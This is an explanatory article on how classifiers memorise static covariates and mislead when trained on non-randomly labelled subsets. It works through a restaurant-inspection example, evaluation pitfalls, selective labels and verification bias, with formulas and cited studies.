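# How classifiers overfit to static covariates when trained on a biased labelled subset

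## What are static covariates, labelled subsets and new cases?

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories, such as "pass" and "fail". A fitting procedure adjusts it to past cases whose category someone has recorded. The recorded category is called the label, and the model's input measurements are called features, or covariates. Static covariates, such as the elevation of a village or the address of a shop, never change for a given person, place or organisation, while dynamic covariates, such as last month's sales, change over time. Labels usually cost money, so an organisation often has them for only some of its cases, and it seldom chose those cases at random.

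A classifier can learn to associate a unit's static covariates with that unit's past outcome, and keep predicting that outcome after conditions have changed. The labelled cases can also differ from the unlabelled ones, so that a model fitted to the labelled cases misclassifies the others.

### An example with 1,000 restaurants

Suppose a city has 1,000 restaurants and inspected 400 of them last year, giving priority to large restaurants and those with many complaints. Each inspection ended in a pass or a fail. The city now wants a model that estimates the risk of failure for all 1,000. For each restaurant, it has three static covariates (district, cuisine and the building, including its floor area) and two dynamic ones (this quarter's complaints and staff turnover). The example assumes that no restaurant moves or changes its menu, although real ones sometimes do.

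The notation is as follows.

- $i$ is the unit, here a restaurant, and $t$ is the time. A case is one restaurant at one time.
- $s_i$ stands for the static features, which carry no $t$ because they do not change.
- $d_{it}$ stands for the dynamic features.
- $y_{it}$ is the outcome: 1 for a fail, 0 for a pass.
- $r_{it}$ is 1 if the city has a label for the case and 0 if it does not. The labelled subset is every case with $r_{it}=1$.

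The model estimates $P(y_{it}=1 \mid s_i, d_{it})$, the probability of a fail given the features.

Chicago does something close to this. In 2015 its health department began using a model to help schedule inspections of more than 15,000 food establishments. *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019) examines that model. Its inputs include facts that rarely change, such as whether an establishment has a licence to sell tobacco, facts that change quickly, such as the day's temperature and recent sanitation complaints nearby, and the result of the last inspection. The department fitted the model to 17,075 routine inspections and left out those that followed a complaint, because complaints can have their own bias. Research elsewhere had found that residents were more likely to report illness from restaurants serving Asian food than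 from those serving American food. The city in the example cannot leave out complaint-driven inspections in the same way, because complaints influenced which places it inspected from the start.

Including static covariates can improve predictions. *UniCA* (2025), a paper on time-series forecasting, compared forecasts with and without them on two datasets. On the more varied dataset, including them lowered one model's average error from 0.672 to 0.655. On the other dataset, the gains were smaller, and the same model's average error rose slightly, from 0.609 to 0.613.

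### Overfitting and the usual scores

Overfitting means that a model fits its training data too closely, including the quirks, and so does worse on new cases than on the cases it was trained on. Error on the training data is therefore a poor estimate of error on new cases; Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, describe it as "sometimes wildly" optimistic. The standard remedy is cross-validation, in which the analyst splits the labelled data into several parts, fits the model on all but one, scores it on the part left out, and repeats this until every part has been left out once.

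For numerical outcomes, such as a hygiene score, a common measure is $R^2$, which compares the model's squared errors with those of a constant guess at the average:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y-\hat{y})^2}{\sum (y-\bar{y})^2}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the average. A perfect model scores 1 and the constant guess scores 0. *The out-of-sample $R^2$* (2023) points out that the value can be negative on new data.

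The usual measure for pass-or-fail outcomes is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly drawn failing restaurant gets a higher risk score than a randomly drawn passing one. The formula in *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) counts a tie as half. A model with no predictive ability scores 0.5.

### A known restaurant next year, or a restaurant never inspected

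Once the city has fitted its model, a "new case" can mean one of the 400 inspected restaurants at a later date, or one of the 600 that the city has never inspected. A model can do well on one kind of new case and badly on the other.

Suppose 100 of the 400 inspected restaurants failed, and the model is an extreme case, a lookup table that stores each building's result and always predicts that result. The next year, the city reinspects the same 400. Of the 100 that failed, 70 fail again and 30 pass; of the 300 that passed, 270 pass again and 30 fail. The lookup table is right about 340 of the 400, or 85%, and its AUROC is 0.80, but it is wrong about all 60 restaurants whose result changed. It has no entries for the 600 uninspected restaurants, so it gives them all the same risk, and its AUROC there is 0.5.

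Suppose a second model, fitted only to complaints and staff turnover, has an AUROC of 0.70 in both groups. Anyone who compared the two models on the inspected restaurants would choose the lookup table, which is useless for the other 600.

High scores can hide the same failure when the outcome is a number. Reich (2026), in *Prediction decomposition for causal analysis*, writes a person's outcome as a constant, plus a fixed personal level $\mu_i$, plus a fluctuation $\epsilon_{it}$ that differs from one period to the next. A model that captures $\mu_i$ perfectly and ignores $\epsilon_{it}$ has

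$$R^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)+\mathrm{Var}(\epsilon)}$$

This comes to about 0.84 with the standard deviations in Reich's simulations, which are 1,400 for the fixed level and 600 for the fluctuation. But the model explains none of the change within a person, because it makes the same prediction for both periods.

Cross-validation has to match how the classifier will be used. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, made this argument for medical predictions, where one patient often supplies many records. Ordinary cross-validation splits records at random. If the city had inspected each restaurant several times, some of a restaurant's inspections would land in the training part and others in the test part, and the score would measure performance only on known restaurants. Grouped validation keeps all the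 records of a unit together, so every test case comes from a unit absent from training. Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings*, recommend ordinary cross-validation for new observations from known groups and grouped validation for new groups. They consider predicting for new groups much more common when the groups are small, like households. Neither version is quite right for predicting a known restaurant's results next year, because the test inspections should then also come later than the training ones.

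The choice between ordinary and grouped cross-validation matters more when features are static. Hornung and colleagues simulated clustered data with five features and ran both kinds 100 times in each setting. When every feature varied freely within a cluster, ordinary cross-validation gave only slightly lower error estimates than grouped cross-validation, and only when there were as few as 10 clusters. When they held one feature constant within each cluster, as family income is constant within a household, ordinary cross-validation gave considerably lower estimates in many settings, though the gap narrowed with 50 clusters. The simulation has no time dimension, so it is relevant to units never seen before, not to change within a known unit.

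Repeated records also make a dataset look bigger than it is. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give the example of 600 short brain recordings from 30 people, 20 each. If recordings from the same person correlate at 0.6, a standard approximation gives

$$N_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{600}{1 + (20-1)\times 0.6} \approx 48.4$$

The 600 recordings carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. For a claim about new people, Baygin and colleagues would prefer to use a sample size of 30. Repeating the cross-validation with new random splits doesn't help either, because the average becomes steadier but still describes performance on people whose recordings were in the training data.

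### Three ways for labels to be missing

The 600 restaurants without labels raise a different issue, which is why the labels are missing. Statisticians distinguish three possibilities.

If the city had chosen its 400 restaurants by lottery, the other labels would be missing completely at random, meaning $r_{it}$ would be independent of the features and the outcome. The labelled restaurants would then differ from the city's restaurants as a whole only by chance.

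Labels are missing at random, a confusing name, when selection depends on the features but tells nothing further about the outcome once the features are fixed:

$$P(r_{it}=1 \mid s_i, d_{it}, y_{it}) = P(r_{it}=1 \mid s_i, d_{it})$$

The city's rule fits this description because complaints and floor area are both in the city's files. Two restaurants with the same features had the same chance of an inspection, whether or not their kitchens were clean.

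Labels are missing not at random when selection still depends on the outcome after accounting for all the model's features. For example, the city might inspect a kitchen because a former cook phoned in a tip or an inspector walking past noticed a smell, and nobody recorded it. The earlier inspection rule would also produce labels missing not at random if the city's records left out floor area and large kitchens failed more often than small ones with otherwise identical records.

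It is hard to tell from the data alone which of these holds, because a direct check would require the missing outcomes. In *Model Evaluation in the Dark*, Dervovic and Cashmore (2025) stress that one needs to know how the data arose. They also warn that scoring a model only on its labelled cases generally gives a biased result unless the labels are missing completely at random. The bias can make the score too low or too high. In a simulation by Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates in the Presence of Label Selection*, a model with a true AUROC of 0.84 scored 0.68 when hard cases were more likely to have labels and 0.91 when easy cases were.

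When labels are missing at random, the labelled restaurants have more complaints and larger premises than the city as a whole, but a restaurant with given features is as likely to fail in one group as in the other:

$$P(y_{it} \mid s_i, d_{it}, r_{it}=1) = P(y_{it} \mid s_i, d_{it})$$

This is a case of covariate shift, in which the distribution of the features differs between the training cases and the target cases but the outcome depends on the features in the same way. Dockès and colleagues show where covariate shift ends, using a model that estimates the size of a tumour from a scan. If researchers discard noisy scans, they select on the image, which is the model's input, and the result is covariate shift. But if they tend to lose patients who received a low dose of contrast agent, this is no longer just covariate shift, because the dose affects how the image looks but is not an input.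 The same image then indicates a different tumour size in the selected patients than in patients at large.

*Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) studies this harder situation in medicine, where the outcome is known only if a doctor decides to test the patient. The doctor can see that a patient is in pain, but the file may not mention it, so tested and untested patients with identical files can differ in risk. Labels that exist only where an earlier decision produced them are called selective labels, and Balachandar and colleagues also give government inspections as an example.

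The missing-at-random assumption is also not enough by itself. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) pairs it with overlap, a separate condition that every combination of features in the target population must have some chance of being labelled. If the city never inspects small cafés that have had no complaints, there are no labels from which to measure how often such cafés fail, and any estimate for them is extrapolated from other restaurants.

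### Two errors, often in the same dataset

Memorising static features and learning from a biased subset are different errors, and either can occur alone. If the city inspected all 1,000 restaurants, there would be no selection, but the lookup table would still miss every change. If the city dropped the static covariates and kept its 400 labels, the model could still misjudge quiet little cafés, because its training data would include few or none.

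Static covariates and biased labelled subsets do occur together. A well-known 2013 study reported that the text of Yelp reviews could identify unhygienic restaurants in Seattle better than the restaurants' inspection history could. Altenburger and Ho (2019), in *Is Yelp Actually Cleaning Up the Restaurant Industry?*, obtained the code and found that the study had used only 612 of about 13,000 inspections, of which 306 had very bad scores and 306 had no violations. The researchers, not the health department, had selected this subset. They had also taken the clean inspections in file order, and the file was sorted by restaurant. As a result, 72% of the clean inspections came from restaurants that appeared more than once, compared with an expected 12% in a random draw. A word peculiar to one restaurant, such as "Chipotle", could then identify that restaurant.

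When Altenburger and Ho drew the clean inspections at random, accuracy from review text fell from 83% to 69%, just below the 71% from inspection history. They attributed the original result to overfitting. That seems right, although the file was also sorted by cuisine, so the new draw changed the mix of cuisines as well as removing most of the repeats. On the full set of inspections, with the two classes weighted equally, review text reached 62% and inspection history 67%. This further drop doesn't isolate the effect of selecting the extremes, because the training data and the scoring method changed at the same time.

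Researchers have mostly studied the two errors separately. Hornung and colleagues cover both clustered data and unequal sampling, but in different sections with different simulations. Reich analyses fixed differences between people and mentions non-random labelling only briefly, as another possible source of bias. *Toward Machine Learning with the Unit as a Primitive* (2026) comes closer to combining the two. It treats differences between units and differences between selection regimes as two axes that can be crossed, so a response may vary along one or both.

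## How does a classifier come to repeat the status quo?

An ordinary classifier can unintentionally come to behave much like the lookup table in the restaurant example, which was designed to store each building's result. This requires static covariates detailed enough to tell the restaurants apart, and outcomes that mostly stay the same from one record to the next. The classifier then makes status-quo predictions, which repeat a restaurant's earlier or usual outcome regardless of what has happened since.

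### Twelve features can single out a restaurant

Suppose the city describes each restaurant with 12 static yes-or-no features, such as whether it has a basement kitchen or stands on a corner. Suppose also that each feature splits the restaurants evenly and that the features are independent of one another. There are then $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ possible combinations and only 400 labelled restaurants. For any one of them, the chance that none of the other 399 has the same combination is

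$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{4096}\right)^{399} \approx 0.91$$

So about 91% of the labelled restaurants have a combination that no other labelled restaurant shares. A restaurant the city has never inspected also has about a 91% chance of matching none of the labelled ones, since the exponent only changes from 399 to 400. A model can therefore use the combination to identify most of the restaurants it was trained on, but most new restaurants have a combination that does not appear in the training data.

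The same calculation appears in research on privacy. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) gives the general form. If a share $p(x)$ of people have the combination of attributes $x$, then someone with that combination is unique among $n$ people with probability $(1-p(x))^{n-1}$. Date of birth, location, marital status and gender singled out 78.7% of the 3 million Americans in a set of census data. In the 1990s a researcher used postcode, date of birth and gender to pick out the medical record of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts. Rocher and colleagues estimate that this match had a 77% chance of being right, and that knowing he had five children would have raised the chance to 99.8%.

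Identification gets harder as the group grows. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, give the example of a technique that identifies 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000. Their model predicts about 21% in a group of 10,000. But a few more features make up for a larger group, as the formula shows for evenly split, independent features:

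| Yes-or-no features | Possible combinations | Unique among 400 | Unique among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 21% | almost none |
| 12 | 4,096 | 91% | 9% |
| 16 | 65,536 | 99% | 86% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | over 99.9% | 99% |

Real features are neither independent nor evenly split, so 12 of them can identify fewer restaurants than this. If each feature were present in only 10% of restaurants, 28% of restaurants ($0.9^{12}$) would have none of the 12 and would look alike. But many static covariates take far more than two values. Floor area to the nearest square metre alone distinguishes many restaurants, and an exact address distinguishes nearly all of them.

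### Ten records each, but still 400 restaurants

Suppose the city has inspected each of the 400 restaurants ten times. The training file now has 4,000 rows for 12 features, but the ten rows from one restaurant resemble each other. How much they add depends on the within-unit correlation $\rho$, also called the intraclass correlation. This is the share of all variation that lies between restaurants, the same ratio as the $R^2$ in Reich's example. *The Kids FACE FEARS Pragmatic Randomized Trial*, which tests therapy for anxious children, assumed a value of 0.5, meaning that half the variation would come from differences between children and between clinics, and half from children changing over time.

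The approximation that reduced 600 brain recordings to about 48 has a general form. With $N$ rows in total and $m$ rows per unit, the effective sample size is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

For the restaurants, a correlation of 0.8 gives $4{,}000/(1+9\times 0.8) \approx 488$. The figure would be 4,000 if rows from the same restaurant were unrelated and 400 if they were identical.

Collecting more records from the same restaurants barely helps. A hundred inspections of each restaurant would produce 40,000 rows but an effective sample size of only 499, and the upper limit is $400/0.8 = 500$. The limit is stricter for static features. A restaurant's floor area is the same in all its rows, so the file contains only 400 floor areas however many rows it has.

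Treating repeated measurements from the same person as independent can produce many false findings. In *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, Alve (2026) simulated health studies with no real link between the sensor data and the diagnosis. Each study had 20 to 80 participants, who each contributed 8 to 30 stretches of data. A sound test at the usual 5% level would report a link in about 5% of such studies. The test that treated every stretch as independent reported a link in 70% to 80% of them, and adding participants did not lower that rate. Alve ran only 40 to 60 simulations per setting, so the percentages are rough, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. All the models were scored on people left out of training, so the false findings came from treating the stretches as independent, not from memorising participants' identities.

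Counting rows also weakens some of the usual protections against overfitting. An analyst might require each group a model forms to have at least ten rows, to keep it from fitting quirks. But if each restaurant has ten rows, a group of ten can be a single restaurant, and the model can still fit that restaurant's quirks.

### Learning the average removes most of the error

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a measure of its error on the training data. Suppose the outcome is a hygiene score with a variance of 100, of which 80 lies between restaurants and 20 within them. A model that predicts the citywide average for every restaurant has a mean squared error of 100. A model that has learned each restaurant's usual score has an error of about 20. If it also used complaints and staff turnover to explain a quarter of the remaining variance, the error would fall to 15.

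Recognising the restaurant is thus worth 80 points, while recognising its changes is worth 5. Anything that helps to tell restaurants apart will therefore score highly in a procedure that only measures total error.

For pass-or-fail outcomes, memorising the restaurants can also keep a model from learning what complaints mean. Logistic regression, a standard model for such outcomes, adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. In the simplest fitting method, each row corrects the weight on complaints by an amount proportional to

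$$(y_{it} - \hat{p}_{it}) \times \text{complaints}_{it}$$

where $\hat{p}_{it}$ is the predicted probability of a fail. Once the static features have brought $\hat{p}_{it}$ close to $y_{it}$ for nearly every row, the difference in the bracket is close to zero and the weight on complaints hardly moves. Only rows where a restaurant departed from its usual result still push on it, and there are few of those. If the city has just one label per restaurant, there are none.

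Many fitting procedures penalise large or numerous weights. Memorising 400 restaurants takes many weights, while a general effect of complaints takes one, so a strong enough penalty can prevent this outcome by favouring the general effect. It will also shrink real effects of the static features.

### Why the old answer comes back

When the city later asks for a new prediction, the restaurant's static features $s_i$ are the same as before and only the dynamic features have moved from $d_{\text{old}}$ to $d_{\text{new}}$. The change in the prediction is

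$$f(s_i, d_{\text{new}}) - f(s_i, d_{\text{old}})$$

If the model has learned little about the dynamic features, this difference is close to zero and the restaurant gets its old label again.

In an invented example, a restaurant that has always passed inspection gets 12 complaints in a quarter, up from 2 in the previous one. In one model, the static features contribute −3 to the log-odds of a fail (the logarithm of the probability of failing divided by the probability of passing), and each complaint adds 0.05, so the estimated risk rises from 5% to 8%. A second model, fitted without static features, starts at −2.5 and adds 0.3 per complaint, so its estimate rises from 13% to 75%. Both models predict a pass before the jump, but only the second then predicts a fail, which would prompt an inspection.

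### Memorisation in decision trees

A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the floor area above 150 square metres?" *A new mixture model for spatiotemporal exceedances with flexible tail dependence* (2026) sets out the standard way to grow one for a numerical outcome. At each step the procedure picks the split that minimises

$$\sum_t \sum_{y_n \in t} \left(y_n - \bar{y}(t)\right)^2$$

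which adds up, over the two new groups $t$, the squared distance of each outcome $y_n$ from its group's average $\bar{y}(t)$. It keeps splitting until the groups reach a minimum size, and a pruning step then removes some of the splits. The final groups are called leaves, and the prediction for a new case is the average outcome of the training cases in its leaf.

Nine successive splits can separate 400 restaurants, since $2^9 = 512$. A split on a static feature sends all ten rows of a restaurant down the same branch, which keeps their similar outcomes together. A split on complaints would scatter the ten rows over both branches, and because their outcomes mostly agree, it would usually reduce the error less. The tree therefore tends to split on static features until a leaf contains little besides one restaurant. If that leaf has reached the minimum size, the tree stops splitting it, and complaints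 can affect the prediction only if an earlier split used them.

Unlike the lookup table, a tree can make predictions for restaurants that weren't in its training data. It assigns an uninspected café to a leaf based on the answers to nine questions, then predicts the average for whichever restaurant is in that leaf, even if the two have little else in common.

A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, each grown on a random resample of the rows. In *Storms prediction*, a 2008 comparison of forecasting methods, a random forest was almost perfect on the rows used to build it and much worse on "out-of-bag" predictions, which for each row use only the trees whose resample left that row out. The out-of-bag score, which many analysts therefore rely on as a safeguard, offers little protection when the same restaurant appears in many rows. If a tree's resample of the 4,000 rows leaves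 out one inspection of a restaurant, the chance that it also leaves out the other nine is only about 1 in 8,000, so the tree was almost certainly grown on at least one other inspection of the same restaurant.

*Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2017) isolated the effect in a simulation of 20 people, 13 labelled as ill and 7 as healthy, with 10 to 20 records each. Each person had their own average level on ten features, but illness had no effect on the features. When records from the same person could fall in both the training and the test data, a random forest reached an AUROC of 0.89 by learning to recognise the people. The features also fluctuated from record to record, so a covariate does not have to be constant to identify a person. Stable personal averages are enough, and in a further simulation so were differences in how much each person's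 records varied.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues were responding to another explanation for such gaps. Little and colleagues had argued that a model may do worse on unfamiliar people because people differ greatly and the training data include no one similar, which would make the grouped test too pessimistic. This may well happen in real data, but it can't explain the 0.89, because the simulated data contained no sign of illness for any model to find.

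### Memorisation in neural networks

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum and then transforms it. One unit is enough to recognise one restaurant. Code the 12 features as +1 for yes and −1 for no, and let the unit's weights equal restaurant $i$'s own features $s_{ij}$. For a restaurant with features $s_j$, the unit computes

$$h_i(s) = \max\left(0,\ \sum_{j=1}^{12} s_{ij}\, s_j - 11\right)$$

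For restaurant $i$ the sum is 12, so the unit outputs 1. Any restaurant that differs in at least one feature has a sum of 10 or less, so the unit outputs 0. The next layer can then add a large positive number to the log-odds if restaurant $i$ failed and a large negative number if it passed. With 400 such units, the network memorises the result of every labelled restaurant, except for the few that have identical features but different results. Fitted networks usually spread each memorised result over many units.

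Hydrologists have studied this question in some detail, because they often fit one network to hundreds of rivers. The network predicts a river's flow from weather, which is dynamic, and from facts about its catchment, the land that drains into it, which are static. *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning* (2019) describes two ways to feed in the static facts. The simpler one attaches them to the weather inputs at every time step. The other uses them to compute an input gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that control how the network processes the weather:

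$$i = \sigma(W_i x_s + b_i)$$

Here $x_s$ holds the static features, $W_i$ and $b_i$ are learned, and $\sigma$ maps each result to a value between 0 and 1. Since $x_s$ never changes, each catchment has one fixed gate. The design is meant to let similar catchments react similarly to rain, but the formula doesn't prevent the network from learning a separate setting for each catchment.

*Accurate Hydrologic Modeling Using Less Information* (Shalev, El-Yaniv and colleagues, 2019) replaced all 27 static catchment features with an identifier for each of 528 American sites. Each identifier was a list of 20 numbers that the network learned during training, with no facts about soil or altitude. On the same sites in other years, the median $R^2$, computed separately for each site, was 0.73 with the lists, 0.73 with the features, 0.73 with both and 0.59 with neither. So at familiar sites, an identifier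 improves predictions as much as a full physical description does. The original network could have scored as well by using its 27 features as an identifier, but this result doesn't prove that it did. The approach can't be used for a river with no flow records, because the network has no data from which to learn its list.

In *Are Deep Learning Models in Hydrology Entity Aware?*, Heudorfer, Gupta and Loritz (2025) compared familiar and unfamiliar catchments. They concluded that the static features "likely" acted as identifiers of catchments or groups of catchments, though the models also made a little real use of what the features describe.

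The river networks did more than repeat the status quo. They scored 0.73 on this measure, while a model that always predicted a site's average flow would score about 0. With nine years of daily data per site, a network could store how each river responds to rain, and its predictions still changed with the weather. If a city has only one label per restaurant, a model can't learn how each restaurant responds to changing conditions, so recognising a restaurant can only recover the level recorded in its label. Even a stored response can go out of date, for instance if someone builds a dam.

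Simple models can memorise much less. Chicago's inspection model is a logistic regression with 16 features, which gives it far too few weights to memorise thousands of individual restaurants. It can still repeat past results for whole groups of restaurants. Kannan and colleagues found that its most influential input was which group of inspectors had made the last visit, which stays fixed until the next visit. For two otherwise identical restaurants, the model puts the odds of a critical violation about 17 times as high for the one last visited by the group that found critical violations most often as for the one last visited by the group that found them least often. The groups may have differed in strictness or may have visited riskier places, and it is impossible to tell which from the data.

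### Why accuracy hides the missed changes

Suppose that 40 of the 400 inspected restaurants change status in the next year, some from pass to fail and some the other way. The lookup table's rule, "predict last year's result", is called a persistence baseline. Compare it with two models that both find 24 of the 40 changes but raise different numbers of false alarms, meaning that they predict a change where none occurs:

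| | Changes found | False alarms | Correct predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence baseline | 0 of 40 | 0 | 360 | 90% |
| Model A | 24 of 40 | 18 | 366 | 91.5% |
| Model B | 24 of 40 | 30 | 354 | 88.5% |

Model A finds 60% of the changes but is only 1.5 percentage points more accurate than the baseline. Model B finds just as many and is less accurate than the baseline. Each change found adds one correct prediction and each false alarm takes one away, so a model beats the baseline on accuracy only if more than half of the changes it predicts are real. A health department might accept a lower share than that, since an unnecessary visit usually does less harm than an outbreak.

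The rarer the changes, the better copying looks. If 8 restaurants out of 400 changed, the baseline would be 98% accurate.

Something similar happened with real inspections in Santa Clara County, California. Bhat, Zhu and Gupta (2026), in *Continuous Risk-Based Scheduling for Food Safety Inspection*, scored restaurants by the result of their last inspection, using

$$\alpha\,(100 - S_{\text{last}})\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

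where $S_{\text{last}}$ is the last inspection score, $t$ is the number of days since then, and $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are constants. The score had some value overall, as the 30% of restaurants it ranked highest accounted for 49% of major violations. But between inspections it can only fall, so a restaurant whose kitchen is getting worse looks safer every day. It flagged none of eight restaurants that the county later closed for vermin. When Bhat and colleagues added customer reviews posted since the last inspection, the system flagged seven of the eight, on average 117 days before closure, along with two or three of the handful of comparison restaurants. Eight closures make a small case study, and the formula uses inspection history and not memorised static features. It has the same weakness all the same, because none of its inputs can register that a kitchen has got worse.

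An evaluation can also depend on the status quo. Chicago tested its model by reordering two months of past inspections and calculating how much sooner inspectors would have reached the restaurants with critical violations. This test is valid only if a restaurant with a violation on one day would have had it on any other day in the period. Kannan and colleagues doubted this because they found that two violations related to food temperature were more common in summer.

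### When the status quo is the right answer

In the example, 360 of the 400 restaurants kept their status, so a model that mostly repeats old results is not necessarily flawed. A restaurant's status can persist for reasons that the static features describe, or for reasons that only happen to coincide with those features.

Suppose 80 of the 400 inspected restaurants have old drains, and 40 of those fail. Of the other 320, 60 fail. A model that has learned the effect of drains gives a restaurant with old drains a 50% risk and any other a 19% risk every year. These predictions are as static as the lookup table's, but they also apply to restaurants the city has never inspected. If the same rates held for those restaurants, the model's AUROC on them would be 0.63, compared with 0.5 for the lookup table. Whether the rates hold depends on how the city chose which restaurants to inspect.

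Suppose another restaurant keeps failing because of a careless manager, and no feature describes the manager. The model can memorise that the restaurant with this floor area, in this district, fails. Its prediction will be correct until a better manager takes over. After that, it will wrongly keep predicting failure, even if the staff turnover figures show the change. Before the manager leaves, the prediction looks the same as it would for a restaurant that fails because of its drains.

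A model often learns a real effect and memorises identities at the same time. In another simulation by Chaibub Neto and colleagues, illness shifted the features and each person's records also resembled one another. The forest's AUROC was 0.97 when the same people could appear in both the training and test data, and 0.95 when they could not. The forest was recognising both the illness and the people, but the 0.97 alone did not show how much each contributed. The researchers also found that a real effect itself creates some identifying information, because it makes ill people's features differ from healthy people's. Similarly, a floor plan that makes a kitchen hard to clean also helps a model recognise the restaurant.

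## What changes when the labelled cases were not chosen at random?

A classifier trained on labelled cases estimates $P(y \mid x, r=1)$, the probability of the outcome among labelled cases, where $x$ stands for all the features, static and dynamic. The city in the restaurant example needs something else. To choose which of the 600 uninspected restaurants to visit, it needs $P(y \mid x, r=0)$. To rank all 1,000, it needs $P(y \mid x)$, which mixes the two:

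$$P(y \mid x) = P(r=1 \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, r=1) + P(r=0 \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, r=0)$$

The city can estimate every term except the last one. Of the 400 inspected restaurants, 100 failed. Without using the features, the city can only say that the citywide failure rate is between 10%, if none of the other 600 would fail, and 70%, if all of them would. The labels alone can't narrow that range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* uses bounds of this kind and credits the approach to 1989 work by the economist Charles Manski.

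To say anything more precise, the city has to know or assume something about how it chose the 400.

### From verification bias to selective labels

Medical researchers have studied a version of this problem since the 1970s. To evaluate a cheap test, they compare it with a definitive one, which doctors seldom order for every patient. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose reading exceeds a threshold, such as 4 ng/ml, so researchers know little about how many of the other men have cancer. The resulting error in the test's estimated accuracy is called verification bias, and Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published an early correction for it in 1983.

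Suppose 1,000 men take a blood test for cancer. The test is positive for 60 of the 100 who have cancer and 90 of the 900 who don't. Doctors then biopsy all 150 men who tested positive and a random tenth of those who tested negative, 4 with cancer and 81 without. Among the biopsied men, the test appears to detect 94% of cancers (60 of 64), though the true rate is 60%. It also appears to be negative for only 47% of men without cancer (81 of 171), though the true rate is 90%. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* describes overestimating the first rate and underestimating the second as the usual pattern.

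The biopsied group does, however, give the correct chance of cancer for each test result. The chance is 40% after a positive result and 4.7% after a negative one, the same as among all 1,000 men, because only the test result determined who had a biopsy. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) explains that these chances are wrong too if doctors also use other information about the patient to decide who has a biopsy.

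Verification bias was common in older research. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites one review that found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, and another that found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major journals.

In machine learning, the current name for this problem comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), which uses bail as its example. A court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases that defendant, and the judge may have noticed things that aren't in the file. The paper's evaluation method, "contraction", relies on some judges being more lenient than others. It takes the defendants a lenient judge released and has the model reject more of them until it is as strict as a second, stricter judge. It then compares how many of the remaining defendants fail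 to appear with how many of those the stricter judge released do. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the core of the problem as having to use data from the same decision system that one hopes to improve.

### Selection on recorded features

If the city chooses which restaurants to inspect using only features in its files, the labels are missing at random, as the biopsy results were. A flexible model with plenty of labels will then give correct probabilities for uninspected restaurants, as long as the city has inspected others of the same kind.

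The problem arises where the labelled cases don't overlap with the unlabelled ones. Suppose the true risk of failure is 30% at a floor area of 50 square metres, 15% at 150 and 25% at 250, and the city inspects only places above 100 square metres. A straight line through the two observable risks predicts a 5% risk for a 50-square-metre café. Because floor area determined which places the city inspected, the model has learned that smaller is safer, which is true only between 150 and 250 square metres.

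*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, which studies decisions such as pre-trial release, argues that standard corrections for sample selection often fail on selective labels, even when the data include everything the decision-maker knew. The reason is again a lack of overlap. Some kinds of cases have no labelled examples, so reweighting can't make up for their absence.

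### Selection on information the model never sees

Suppose some restaurants have vermin inside the walls. An inspector who visits will find it and fail the restaurant, but nothing in the city's files gives it away. Let $u=1$ for a restaurant with vermin, and let the share of such restaurants be $\pi$ whatever the features. Staff sometimes phone in a tip, so the city inspects these restaurants more often. Write

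- $a(x) = P(r=1 \mid x, u=1)$ for the chance of an inspection if there is vermin, and
- $b(x) = P(r=1 \mid x, u=0)$ for the chance if there is none.

By Bayes' rule, the probabilities of vermin and of no vermin among inspected restaurants are

$$P(u=1 \mid x, r=1) = \frac{\pi\, a(x)}{P(r=1 \mid x)}, \qquad P(u=0 \mid x, r=1) = \frac{(1-\pi)\, b(x)}{P(r=1 \mid x)}$$

Dividing the first by the second cancels the denominators and gives the odds:

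$$\frac{P(u=1 \mid x, r=1)}{P(u=0 \mid x, r=1)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{a(x)}{b(x)}$$

For uninspected restaurants, the chances of no inspection replace the chances of an inspection:

$$\frac{P(u=1 \mid x, r=0)}{P(u=0 \mid x, r=0)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{1-a(x)}{1-b(x)}$$

Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, derive these formulas for patients whom doctors choose to test.

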